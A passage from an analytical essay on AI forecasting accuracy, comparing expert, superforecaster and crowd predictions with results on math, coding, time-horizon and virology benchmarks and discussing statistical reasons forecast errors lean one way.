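| End of 2025 | 40.7% | roughly 61% to 71% |
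| September 2026 | roughly 54% to 63% | 94% |

On the original problems, the September 2026 score would be near the median expert's forecast of 55% for the end of 2027. It would have arrived more than a year early, but it would not be in the upper tail of the forecasts. On sound problems, even the 2025 result would be far above the experts' 75th percentile of 41.3%.

The official ruling may use the original problems, since Murphy and colleagues promised to seek tests on them. But the experts were trying to judge how good AI would become at mathematics, and they wouldn't have forecast 90% or more for 2030 if they had known that nearly half the answer key might be wrong. The sound problems are therefore a better test of their forecasts, and results on those problems show that the experts greatly underestimated progress. They did so partly because the starting figure of 19% understated what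 o4-mini could do.

Epoch AI also raised the token limit in its standard test setup from 100,000 to 1,000,000. GPT-5's score rose only from 25% to 29% with the higher limit, but newer models may make better use of it.

### LiveCodeBench Pro and its fifteen problems

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI systems on problems from programming competitions, sorted by difficulty. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The benchmark's developers keep replacing the problems, and later sets may be harder, but the institute says the result for this question can no longer be lower than 33%.

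A commenter objected that this set had only fifteen hard problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. A score of 33% is five problems, and the experts' 14% for 2026 is about two. The commenter also pointed out that the four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, so they had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 raised that total to five. By this count, the progress is less impressive than one model going from one to five.

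Luck could account for some of the jump. A model that can solve 14% of such problems on average will get at least five out of fifteen right about one time in twenty. If four equally good models take the test, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 18%. The best score on a small test always partly reflects luck, so forecasters should predict a top score a little higher than the ability they expect would produce on average.

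Luck is a much poorer explanation for Todd's figure of 53% by the end of 2025. That score equals eight out of fifteen, and a model with a true rate of 14% would do that well less than once in two thousand attempts. The timing is slightly odd, because the institute had reported 33% as the new high after 20 December. Todd may be dating the score by the model's release rather than by the test. The figure could also come from confusion with an older result, since the best model in mid-2025 scored 53% on the medium problems and 0% on the hard ones. A later test on a hard set of the same size is a likelier explanation. The case against the experts' forecast doesn't depend on the 53% figure, because they expected a score of 33% to take five years and it took a few weeks at most.

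We can't say at which percentile either score fell, because the institute's summary gives only medians for the experts. A quarter of the superforecasters were much more optimistic, expecting at least 60% by 2030.

### How long a task AI can finish

Scores on a fixed test stop being informative once systems approach 100%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure without a ceiling. METR gives a system software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each takes a human expert, and estimates the system's 80% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

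The panel forecast it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

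That result had already passed the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. To grow from 1.5 hours to the experts' median of 3.4 by the end of December, the time horizon had to double about 1.2 times, or about once every seven months. Mythos accounted for nearly all of that growth within three weeks of the survey's opening. Nearly eight months remained for another model to make up the remaining 18 minutes, and by late October Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours was on track.

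The panel's forecasts for a time horizon of 8 hours suggest that many members expected progress to slow sharply. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts' medians imply one doubling in seven months and then another in roughly three years. No single expert necessarily held both views, but the medians are hard to reconcile with a steady trend.

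The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts here, which is unusual. They had also revised their views more since the previous summer. The organisers asked both groups then, and again in this survey, how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The average forecast rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters who answered both times and by 0.20 among experts.

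### When will AI solve a famous problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In the panel's second survey, taken in August and September 2025, respondents estimated the probability that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving one.

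In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 81% or more. Interpolating between the median answers gives an even chance by about 2037. That is seventeen years earlier than in a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. The two groups were asked different questions, and the panel answered just after AI had reached gold level at the mathematical olympiad. These differences probably explain some of the gap.

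In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, although formal validation could take several years. He also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

On this evidence, the median AI researcher's forecast in 2024 was about 28 years too late. The panel's experts were also surprised, but they had given the result a 10% chance by the end of 2027, so it did not fall beyond the upper tail of their forecasts. That 10% is close to the 8.6% chance that experts in the 2022 tournament gave to olympiad gold by 2025.

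The panel's official answer for 2027 will nevertheless be no, because the question requires the Clay Institute to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he found the two-year rule in the small print and therefore gave only 2% for 2027, against 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The proof of the Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to recognition, so even 2030 is uncertain.

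As a result, experts who gave 10% for 2027 will lose points for expecting too much, even though the solution appeared sooner than nearly all of them thought likely. Anyone who uses a forecast like this to decide when safeguards must be ready needs the date of the capability, which came at least two years before the earliest possible official recognition.

Optimists on the panel cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Journalists later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Pessimists cited the Clay Institute's president, who said that June that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems. They also pointed to the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. Mayland treated Hassabis's statement as the most important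 piece of evidence, though he wondered whether it was hype. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes a few months later than Hassabis had estimated his own company would.

Spectacular solutions are a poor guide to how reliably AI can solve open mathematical problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". They ran a controlled test of five AI systems on 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Each system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer could check, without human help and for no more than $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

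The test was hard. Bloom chose the problems out of 652 for their interest and difficulty, and some of Erdős's easier problems were unavailable because AI systems had already solved them. One solution is enough for a yes to the panel's question, so the unreported failures don't affect the answer, but they matter to anyone who wants to use it to estimate how often AI would solve a hard problem of their own.

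### Todd's grading of his own forecasts

Todd had more reason than most to expect fast progress. In March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and he recalls that many readers accused him of believing company hype. He joined the panel that August. In October 2026 he compared his forecasts with the results and concluded that he had been too cautious.

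| Question | Todd's forecast | Latest figure he gives |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | on track |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion a year | possibly too high |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027 | 7% | apparently solved in September 2026 |

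Apart from the Millennium question, he counts three forecasts inside his stated intervals, including one about AI's use at work, and two misses, both much too low. His first miss may be smaller than he thinks. The panel's first survey asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, but not 2026. His 32% forecast is close to the experts' median of 31% for 2025, so it may have been for that date. If so, it was nine points too low.

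Grading in October also favours the conclusion that forecasts were too low, because a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. His revenue forecast might still prove too high, which would make it the third miss.

Todd names two mistakes. The first was about which trend to follow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the older one. He often put his forecasts halfway between the two. The faster pace continued, and he thinks he should also have given more weight to further acceleration.

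His second mistake was thinking in percentage points, so he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12% than one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

FrontierMath's history only partly supports the second point. Murphy and colleagues put the best score at 1.03% in June 2024, and it was 19% by April 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line gives 34% for the end of 2025, and extending it in log-odds gives 77%. The result was 40.7%, much closer to the straight line. For September 2026, the straight line gives 50% and the log-odds trend gives 98%. The result of 94% is much closer to the log-odds trend, but the corrected problems account for a good part of that. The starting score of 1.03% also came from solving just three problems, so one lucky answer would change the log-odds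 trend considerably.

The straight line is stronger evidence against the panel's forecast. It reaches 77% at the end of 2027, while the median expert expected 55% by then. The typical expert therefore assumed that progress would slow down even in percentage points, which is a version of Todd's first mistake.

A more accurate baseline would not have improved every forecast. Most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. The organisers had shown them a baseline of 2% from an early draft of a study, and the later version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel had in effect predicted a doubling, and doubling 4.1% would have given 8.2%, which is further from the actual figure than the original forecast.

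Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, followed by experts, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. The panel's data support this ranking for the public on FrontierMath, where the public's median for 2030 was 25 points below the experts'. The data don't clearly support it for superforecasters, who matched the experts on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems and were slightly ahead of them on METR's time horizon.

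## Forecasts of dangerous biological and cyber capability

Several AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot with a virologist's knowledge could help someone start an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how large this danger is and when AI would reach particular capabilities. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute published the results in July 2025. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

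In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a certain standard on a test in early 2026. They also considered what would happen if AI enabled many non-experts to make live influenza virus, and how much safeguards would help.

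| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. The order of the two highest figures is odd, because half of all non-experts actually making a virus sounds more alarming than a good test result. Perhaps the experts took the test result as a sign of wider abilities, but the difference may also be noise in answers about very rare events.

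These figures also suggest that the typical expert gave AI at most a 20% chance of reaching the standard by early 2026. The overall risk of 0.3% is an average of the risk with the capability, 1.5%, and the risk without it, weighted by the probability of each. If *p* is the probability that AI would reach the standard by then, *p* × 1.5% can't be more than 0.3%, so *p* is at most 20%. Medians from a group needn't be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs should be, but this limit agrees with the dates participants gave, since most expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

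### The virology test

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Specialists averaged about 22% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test.

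The institute asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than beating a typical virologist. The median participant expected this only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, explains that the comparison with human teams came after the forecasts. The institute and SecureBio ran that comparison and found that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

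The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late, but much of the error was about what AI could already do. SecureBio researcher Cai (2025) reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, matched the median virologist on the test. That release came more than six months before the survey began, but the participants couldn't have known the model's result because SecureBio didn't publish it until April 2025. They also had to guess how well the human teams would do. Someone who expected the best team to score 80% could have predicted AI's score perfectly and still have given a date that was years too late.

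The institute thinks AI has probably met a second standard, for long written answers about creating biological threats. As with olympiad gold, a count this early can only include capabilities that came sooner than forecast, so it doesn't show that the participants were too cautious about all thirteen.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey estimated the probability that each of OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models would rise by the end of 2025. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before accounting for any safeguards.

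| Area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | no ruling, as OpenAI dropped the category |

Two of the increases came within months. Binksmith and colleagues report that before OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, o3-mini reached a medium rating on autonomy, and Deep Research, an OpenAI research agent, reached a medium rating on cybersecurity. Deep Research scored 70% on OpenAI's internal set of professional hacking exercises, compared with 23% for o1. The respondents had thought a medium cybersecurity rating was more likely than not, although they underestimated scores on Cybench.

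The 30% forecast for biology and related fields looks worse, but a single yes is weak evidence against it, since three in ten events given that probability should happen. Someone who had said 60% would have given the outcome only twice the probability. Even the three increases together aren't very surprising. If they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.65, or about 12%, and it was probably higher because one improved model can raise several ratings. Forecasters on Metaculus, which had a copy of the biology question, at one point gave a yes only a 10% chance. A yes is stronger evidence against their forecast, but they still considered it possible.

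Under OpenAI's old definition, a model was high risk if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training create a threat of any kind. According to Epoch AI, many respondents argued that new kinds of threat would be too difficult, which seems to have been correct. But they also didn't expect AI to help people with basic training much, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that part of the definition.

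The yes answer to this question depends on judgement. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to go unanswered, because the new framework defined biological risk differently. OpenAI had rated o3 below high under that framework, after describing Deep Research as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Epoch AI also cites the virology result as evidence that forecasters underestimate how much AI helps people in biology, but that study compared answers on a test, and nobody in it used AI for laboratory work.

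### Beginners in a real laboratory

A test question supplies the technical details that a model needs. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, recognise a wrong answer, or have the practical skill to follow a right one. SecureBio directors Mueller and Donoughe (2026) acknowledge in *2025 in Review* that how test scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

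Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters. These included o3, which had matched the best team of virologists.

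Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only four people in the AI group completed all three, or 5.2%, compared with five in the internet group, or 6.6%. The AI group did better on four of the trial's five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and even this gap fell just short of statistical significance. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that the models gave some help.

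There were only nine complete successes, so one or two lucky people could have reversed the order of the groups. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results across tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from these models, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

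*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when beginners worked only at a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone were often more accurate than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

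The models were also often wrong, and for the DNA task they frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the 2025 result will not hold for long, but better answers will help less if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak say they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and they warn biosecurity professionals against relying on that obstacle.

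### Forecasts of the trial were too high

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. The table gives their median forecasts for the share of each group that would complete all three tasks, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

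| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The overall forecast for the AI group was too high by about 1.9 in log-odds, as large as the 2021 crowd's error on MATH but in the opposite direction. The small sample can't explain this error, because even if the true success rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1 in 200.

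The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed. They may also have overestimated how much AI would help, but that is less certain. Their medians imply that AI would roughly double the success rate. Hong and colleagues estimate that it multiplied the rate by 1.32 across the three tasks, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35, which includes a doubling. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but the ratio between their forecasts with and without AI almost exactly matched the 1.32 estimate.

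After seeing the results, respondents predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, only one more than in 2025. That is a very small increase for a year of AI progress, especially if the newer models have stopped recommending the wrong materials. The forecasters expected too much in 2025 and may then have corrected too far.

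### From a test score to an epidemic

The 2025 study implied that experts would raise their estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic fivefold, to around 1.5%, once AI matched the best virologists on the test. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters, after o3 had reached that level, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%. These were not necessarily the same people, some may not have known about the test result, and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. People may also be poor at predicting how news will change their minds. The institute planned to ask its original participants again.

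The trial changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it.

In a post published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, explains why AI passing the virology test matters even if the trial found little effect. While AI did worse than experts on such tests, a developer could cite the scores as evidence that the risk was low. Now that AI does better, the scores can't show this, and someone has to measure what people can actually do with a model, which is slow. The trial took a four-person team more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new leading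 models while it was running.

A trial can show whether a forecast about beginners was right, but forecasts of the epidemic itself are much harder to check. If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, a year without an epidemic favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. It would take nearly 250 such years in a row to favour it by twenty to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, though people can cause an epidemic without AI.

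## Is the error asymmetric? The cases compared

Enough benchmark forecasts have resolved to examine whether their errors tend to fall in one direction, though forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic can't be checked yet. The table collects forecasts of percentage scores from the earlier contests, surveys and panels. Errors are in log-odds, adjusted for guessing on MMLU.

| Forecasters | Made | Months ahead | Benchmark | Median | Upper quantile | Result | Error |
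|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Sept 2021 | 9 | MATH | 12.7% | result above the 95th | 50.3% | 1.94 too low |
| Hypermind | Sept 2021 | 9 | MMLU | 57.1% | result above the 95th | 67.5% | 0.56 too low |
| Hypermind | Sept 2021 | 9 | Something Something v2 | 73.0% | result within range | 75.3% | 0.12 too low |
| Hypermind | Sept 2021 | 9 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | result within range | 66.6% | 0.18 too high |
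| Hypermind | Sept 2021 | 45 | MATH | 52% | top of range about 60% | at least 94.8% | at least 2.82 too low |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | 11 | MATH | 74% | 83% (75th) | 69.6% | 0.22 too high |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | 11 | MMLU | about 82% | not known | 86.4% | about 0.3 too low |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | 35 | MATH | 88% | not known | at least 94.8% | at least 0.91 too low |
| Hypermind | Aug 2022 | 10 | MATH | 64.1% | result within range | 69.6% | 0.25 too low |
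| Hypermind | Aug 2022 | 10 | MMLU | 72.5% | result far above range | 86.4% | 0.96 too low |
| Tournament experts | Oct 2022 | 20 | MATH | 80% | 95% (95th) | about 90% | about 0.8 too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Dec 2024 | 12 | Cybench | 62% | not known | 82% | 1.03 too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Dec 2024 | 12 | OSWorld | 60% | not known | 72.6% | 0.57 too low |
| AI 2025 survey | Dec 2024 | 12 | FrontierMath | 40% | not known | 40.7% | 0.03 too low |
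| AI 2025 survey | Dec 2024 | 12 | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | not known | 80.9% | 0.55 too high |
| Metaculus | early 2025 | about 11 | FrontierMath | 65.7% | 78.5% (75th) | 40.7% | 1.03 too high |
| Harvard students | Feb 2025 | 10 | FrontierMath | 72.5% | not known | 40.7% | 1.35 too high |
| Harvard students | Feb 2025 | 10 | SWE-bench Verified | 94.2% | not known | 80.9% | 1.34 too high |
| Harvard students | Feb 2025 | 10 | Cybench | 81.2% | not known | 82% | 0.05 too low |
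| Panel experts | summer 2025 | 5 | FrontierMath | 31% | 41.3% (75th) | 40.7% | 0.42 too low |
| Panel experts | summer 2025 | 29 | FrontierMath | 55% | 70% (75th) | at least 94% | at least 2.55 too low |
| Panel experts | Dec 2025 | 12 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | not known | at least 33% | at least 1.11 too low |

The 2022 tournament's result is an estimate based on the participants' own probabilities. Converting the 94% on FrontierMath to a score on the original problems, some of which were faulty, would reduce the panel's error so far for 2027 to at most about 0.3.

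Of the 18 forecasts for dates within a year, 12 were too low and 6 too high. The median error was about 0.2 on the low side, equivalent to forecasting 50% when the result was about 55%. If forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, at least 12 of 18 would be too low about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that forecasts tend to be too low. The strength of the evidence also depends on which groups are counted. Without the students and the fifteen Metaculus forecasters, a small group who answered soon after o3's jump, 11 of 14 forecasts were too low. At least that many would be too low by chance about 3% of the time.

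All four forecasts for more than a year ahead were too low, three of them by 0.9 or more.

### Two misses out of four

In the 2021 contest, two of the four results for June 2022 were above the crowd's 95th percentile. If the forecasts were calibrated and the results independent, each result had a 5% chance of landing there, and the probability of two or more was

1 − 0.95⁴ − 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³ = 0.014,

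or 1.4%. Two results below the 5th percentile would have seemed just as remarkable, so a fairer figure is about 2.8%.

The results weren't independent, though. The MATH and MMLU records both rose because companies had trained better language models, so anyone who underestimated those models would have forecast too low on both. If the surprises on the four benchmarks follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of two or more upper-tail misses rises from 1.4% to about 4%. If the four always moved together, it would be 5%, the same as for a single question.

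The loss of evidence is easier to see by comparing two hypotheses. Suppose the forecasters are either calibrated or so biased that results exceed their 95th percentile 30% of the time. With independent results, two misses and two ordinary results favour bias by

(0.3² × 0.7²) / (0.05² × 0.95²),

or about 20 to 1. If a single advance caused both misses, they count as one, and the ratio falls to (0.3 × 0.7²) / (0.05 × 0.95²), or about 3 to 1. That would move someone who began undecided to a 77% belief in bias, instead of 95%.

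Adding more benchmarks for the same date helps little. If each pair of *n* forecast errors has correlation *r*, their average is as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, four benchmarks are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

Epoch AI reports that scores on the AI 2025 survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated across models, perhaps because the benchmarks measure the same underlying ability. Forecast errors needn't be as closely related. The survey's median forecasts were far too low on Cybench but too high on SWE-bench Verified, so a general surprise about AI can't have caused both errors.

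The same problem weakens the evidence from the larger Metaculus tournament, in which 15 of 32 benchmark results landed above the crowd's upper quartile. If the crowd were well calibrated and the 32 questions were independent, 15 or more results would land that high about 0.6% of the time. But if questions about the same measure always moved together, the equivalent result would be about 6 of the 13 measures, which would happen 8% of the time. The true probability is presumably between those figures.

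Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU in 2023, after seeing the first year's results. That makes three upper-tail misses in six questions, which would have a probability of about 0.2% if the forecasters were well calibrated and the questions were independent. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast the same two scores in 2022 without any such miss, so the evidence of poor calibration is much stronger for Hypermind's crowd than for forecasters generally.

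### What happens when a record can't fall

A benchmark record can rise or stay the same but can't fall, so large underestimates are more common than large overestimates even when a forecaster has every probability right. Suppose the record is 20% and the true chances for next year are as follows.

| Next year's record | Probability | Result minus the median forecast of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −5 points |
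| 25% | 30% | 0 |
| 40% | 25% | +15 points |
| 70% | 5% | +45 points |

A forecaster who knows these chances and forecasts the median will be too high 40% of the time and too low 30% of the time. Yet the average result will be four points above the forecast, because the underestimates, though less frequent, are much larger. Anyone who averaged the errors would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was biased.

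The real cases have the same skew. If nobody had improved on the MATH record by June 2022, the crowd's forecast would have been only 0.67 too high in log-odds. It was actually 1.94 too low, and the error could have been even larger.

Forecasters know that records only rise and can allow for it, so their 95th percentiles should still be accurate. In the example, the 95th percentile is 40%, and the record exceeds it exactly 5% of the time. The 2021 crowd should also have had a long upper tail. The fact that records can't fall explains why the crowd's error on MATH was so large, but not why so many results were beyond its 95th percentile.

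Forecasters may also forget that a record score is the best of many attempts. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of making a particular breakthrough, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A forecaster who considers only a typical company's chance will put the probability of a breakthrough far too low.

### Which surprises get counted

Large misses get more attention than good forecasts. One reader of *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt's review of the 2022 results, commented that no other post that year on the forum LessWrong had made them feel "more doomy about AI risk", though "perhaps for no particularly good reason". The reader was disturbed to see capable people give something a tiny chance and then to watch it happen.

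Literature reviews can overgeneralize from such cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023. They did underestimate progress on MMLU that year, but two of the three main MATH forecasts were slightly too high, and only Hypermind's MMLU forecast missed badly. The review also cites o3's jump on FrontierMath, but it was published before anyone could know that many people who made forecasts after the jump had overestimated progress.

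The remedy is to count every question in a set that somebody fixed in advance. The four benchmarks of 2021 and the five of the AI 2025 survey are such sets. So are the questions in an older study, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), which found no lean towards underestimation. It used Metaculus forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Of the sixteen numerical questions with a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress, eight had results that indicated faster or less safe progress than forecast, and eight had results that indicated slower or safer progress.

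The error went the other way on Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether some development would happen by a certain date, typically within a few months. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions were independent, so few would happen about 2.5% of the time. Dillon points out that the questions probably weren't independent, and using the more cautious quarter of forecasters raises the figure to 25%. He concludes that he found weak evidence that people expected too much progress.

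His date questions show that early results can mislead when they leave out questions that are still open. In six of the seven questions that had answers, the event came earlier than the median forecast, which suggests underestimation. Across all the questions, including the open ones, forecasters gave eleven events at least a 25% chance of having happened by then. Adding up the lowest probabilities consistent with their quartiles gives a minimum expected total of 5.75 events, but only four had happened, or five if one disputed case counts.

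The comparison table also has this problem slightly. It includes the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and FrontierMath in 2027 only because scores have already passed those forecasts.

The choice of questions may also distort the record. People tend to ask about prominent benchmarks, which attract work. According to Epoch AI, some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. By contrast, Dillon found scores that had hardly moved, apparently because nobody had tried to raise them.

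When companies work specifically to raise their scores on a benchmark, it becomes an unreliable guide to AI's progress elsewhere. But a low forecast is still just as wrong, because forecasters were asked to predict the score and could see that companies were competing for it. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters took this competition into account, and their forecasts were too high.

### Staying too close to the current score

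A benchmark record can't fall, so forecasters who stay too close to it will guess too low whenever it rises much. Psychologists call this pull towards an available number anchoring. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, though the wheel was obviously irrelevant.

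Metaculus gives an example from AI in which its professional forecasters predicted how AI forecasting programs would do in one of its quarterly contests. The programs ranked 277th and 299th at the time, and the professionals gave a probability of 0.7% to the outcome that later occurred. AI systems answering the same question gave it 81%. The AI systems had failed to find the current rankings, so they could not anchor on them.

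This is a poor argument for ignoring the current score, because the same professionals had beaten the best AI systems in every season up to then. Anchoring can also raise forecasts as easily as lower them. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey who started from o3's inflated scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified made forecasts that were too high. Anchoring convincingly explains cases where the starting figure was low or out of date, such as the superforecasters' first MATH forecast in 2022, but it doesn't predict underestimation everywhere.

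### Straight lines on an S-shaped scale

People are bad at extrapolating exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to extend the series. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

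Yearly gains in benchmark scores grow at first, then shrink as the scores approach 100%. Suppose a score starts at 2% and rises by 1.5 in log-odds every year, while a forecaster expects each year's gain in percentage points to equal the previous year's.

| Year | Score | Forecast made a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 1 | 8% | |
| 2 | 29% | 15% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 100% |

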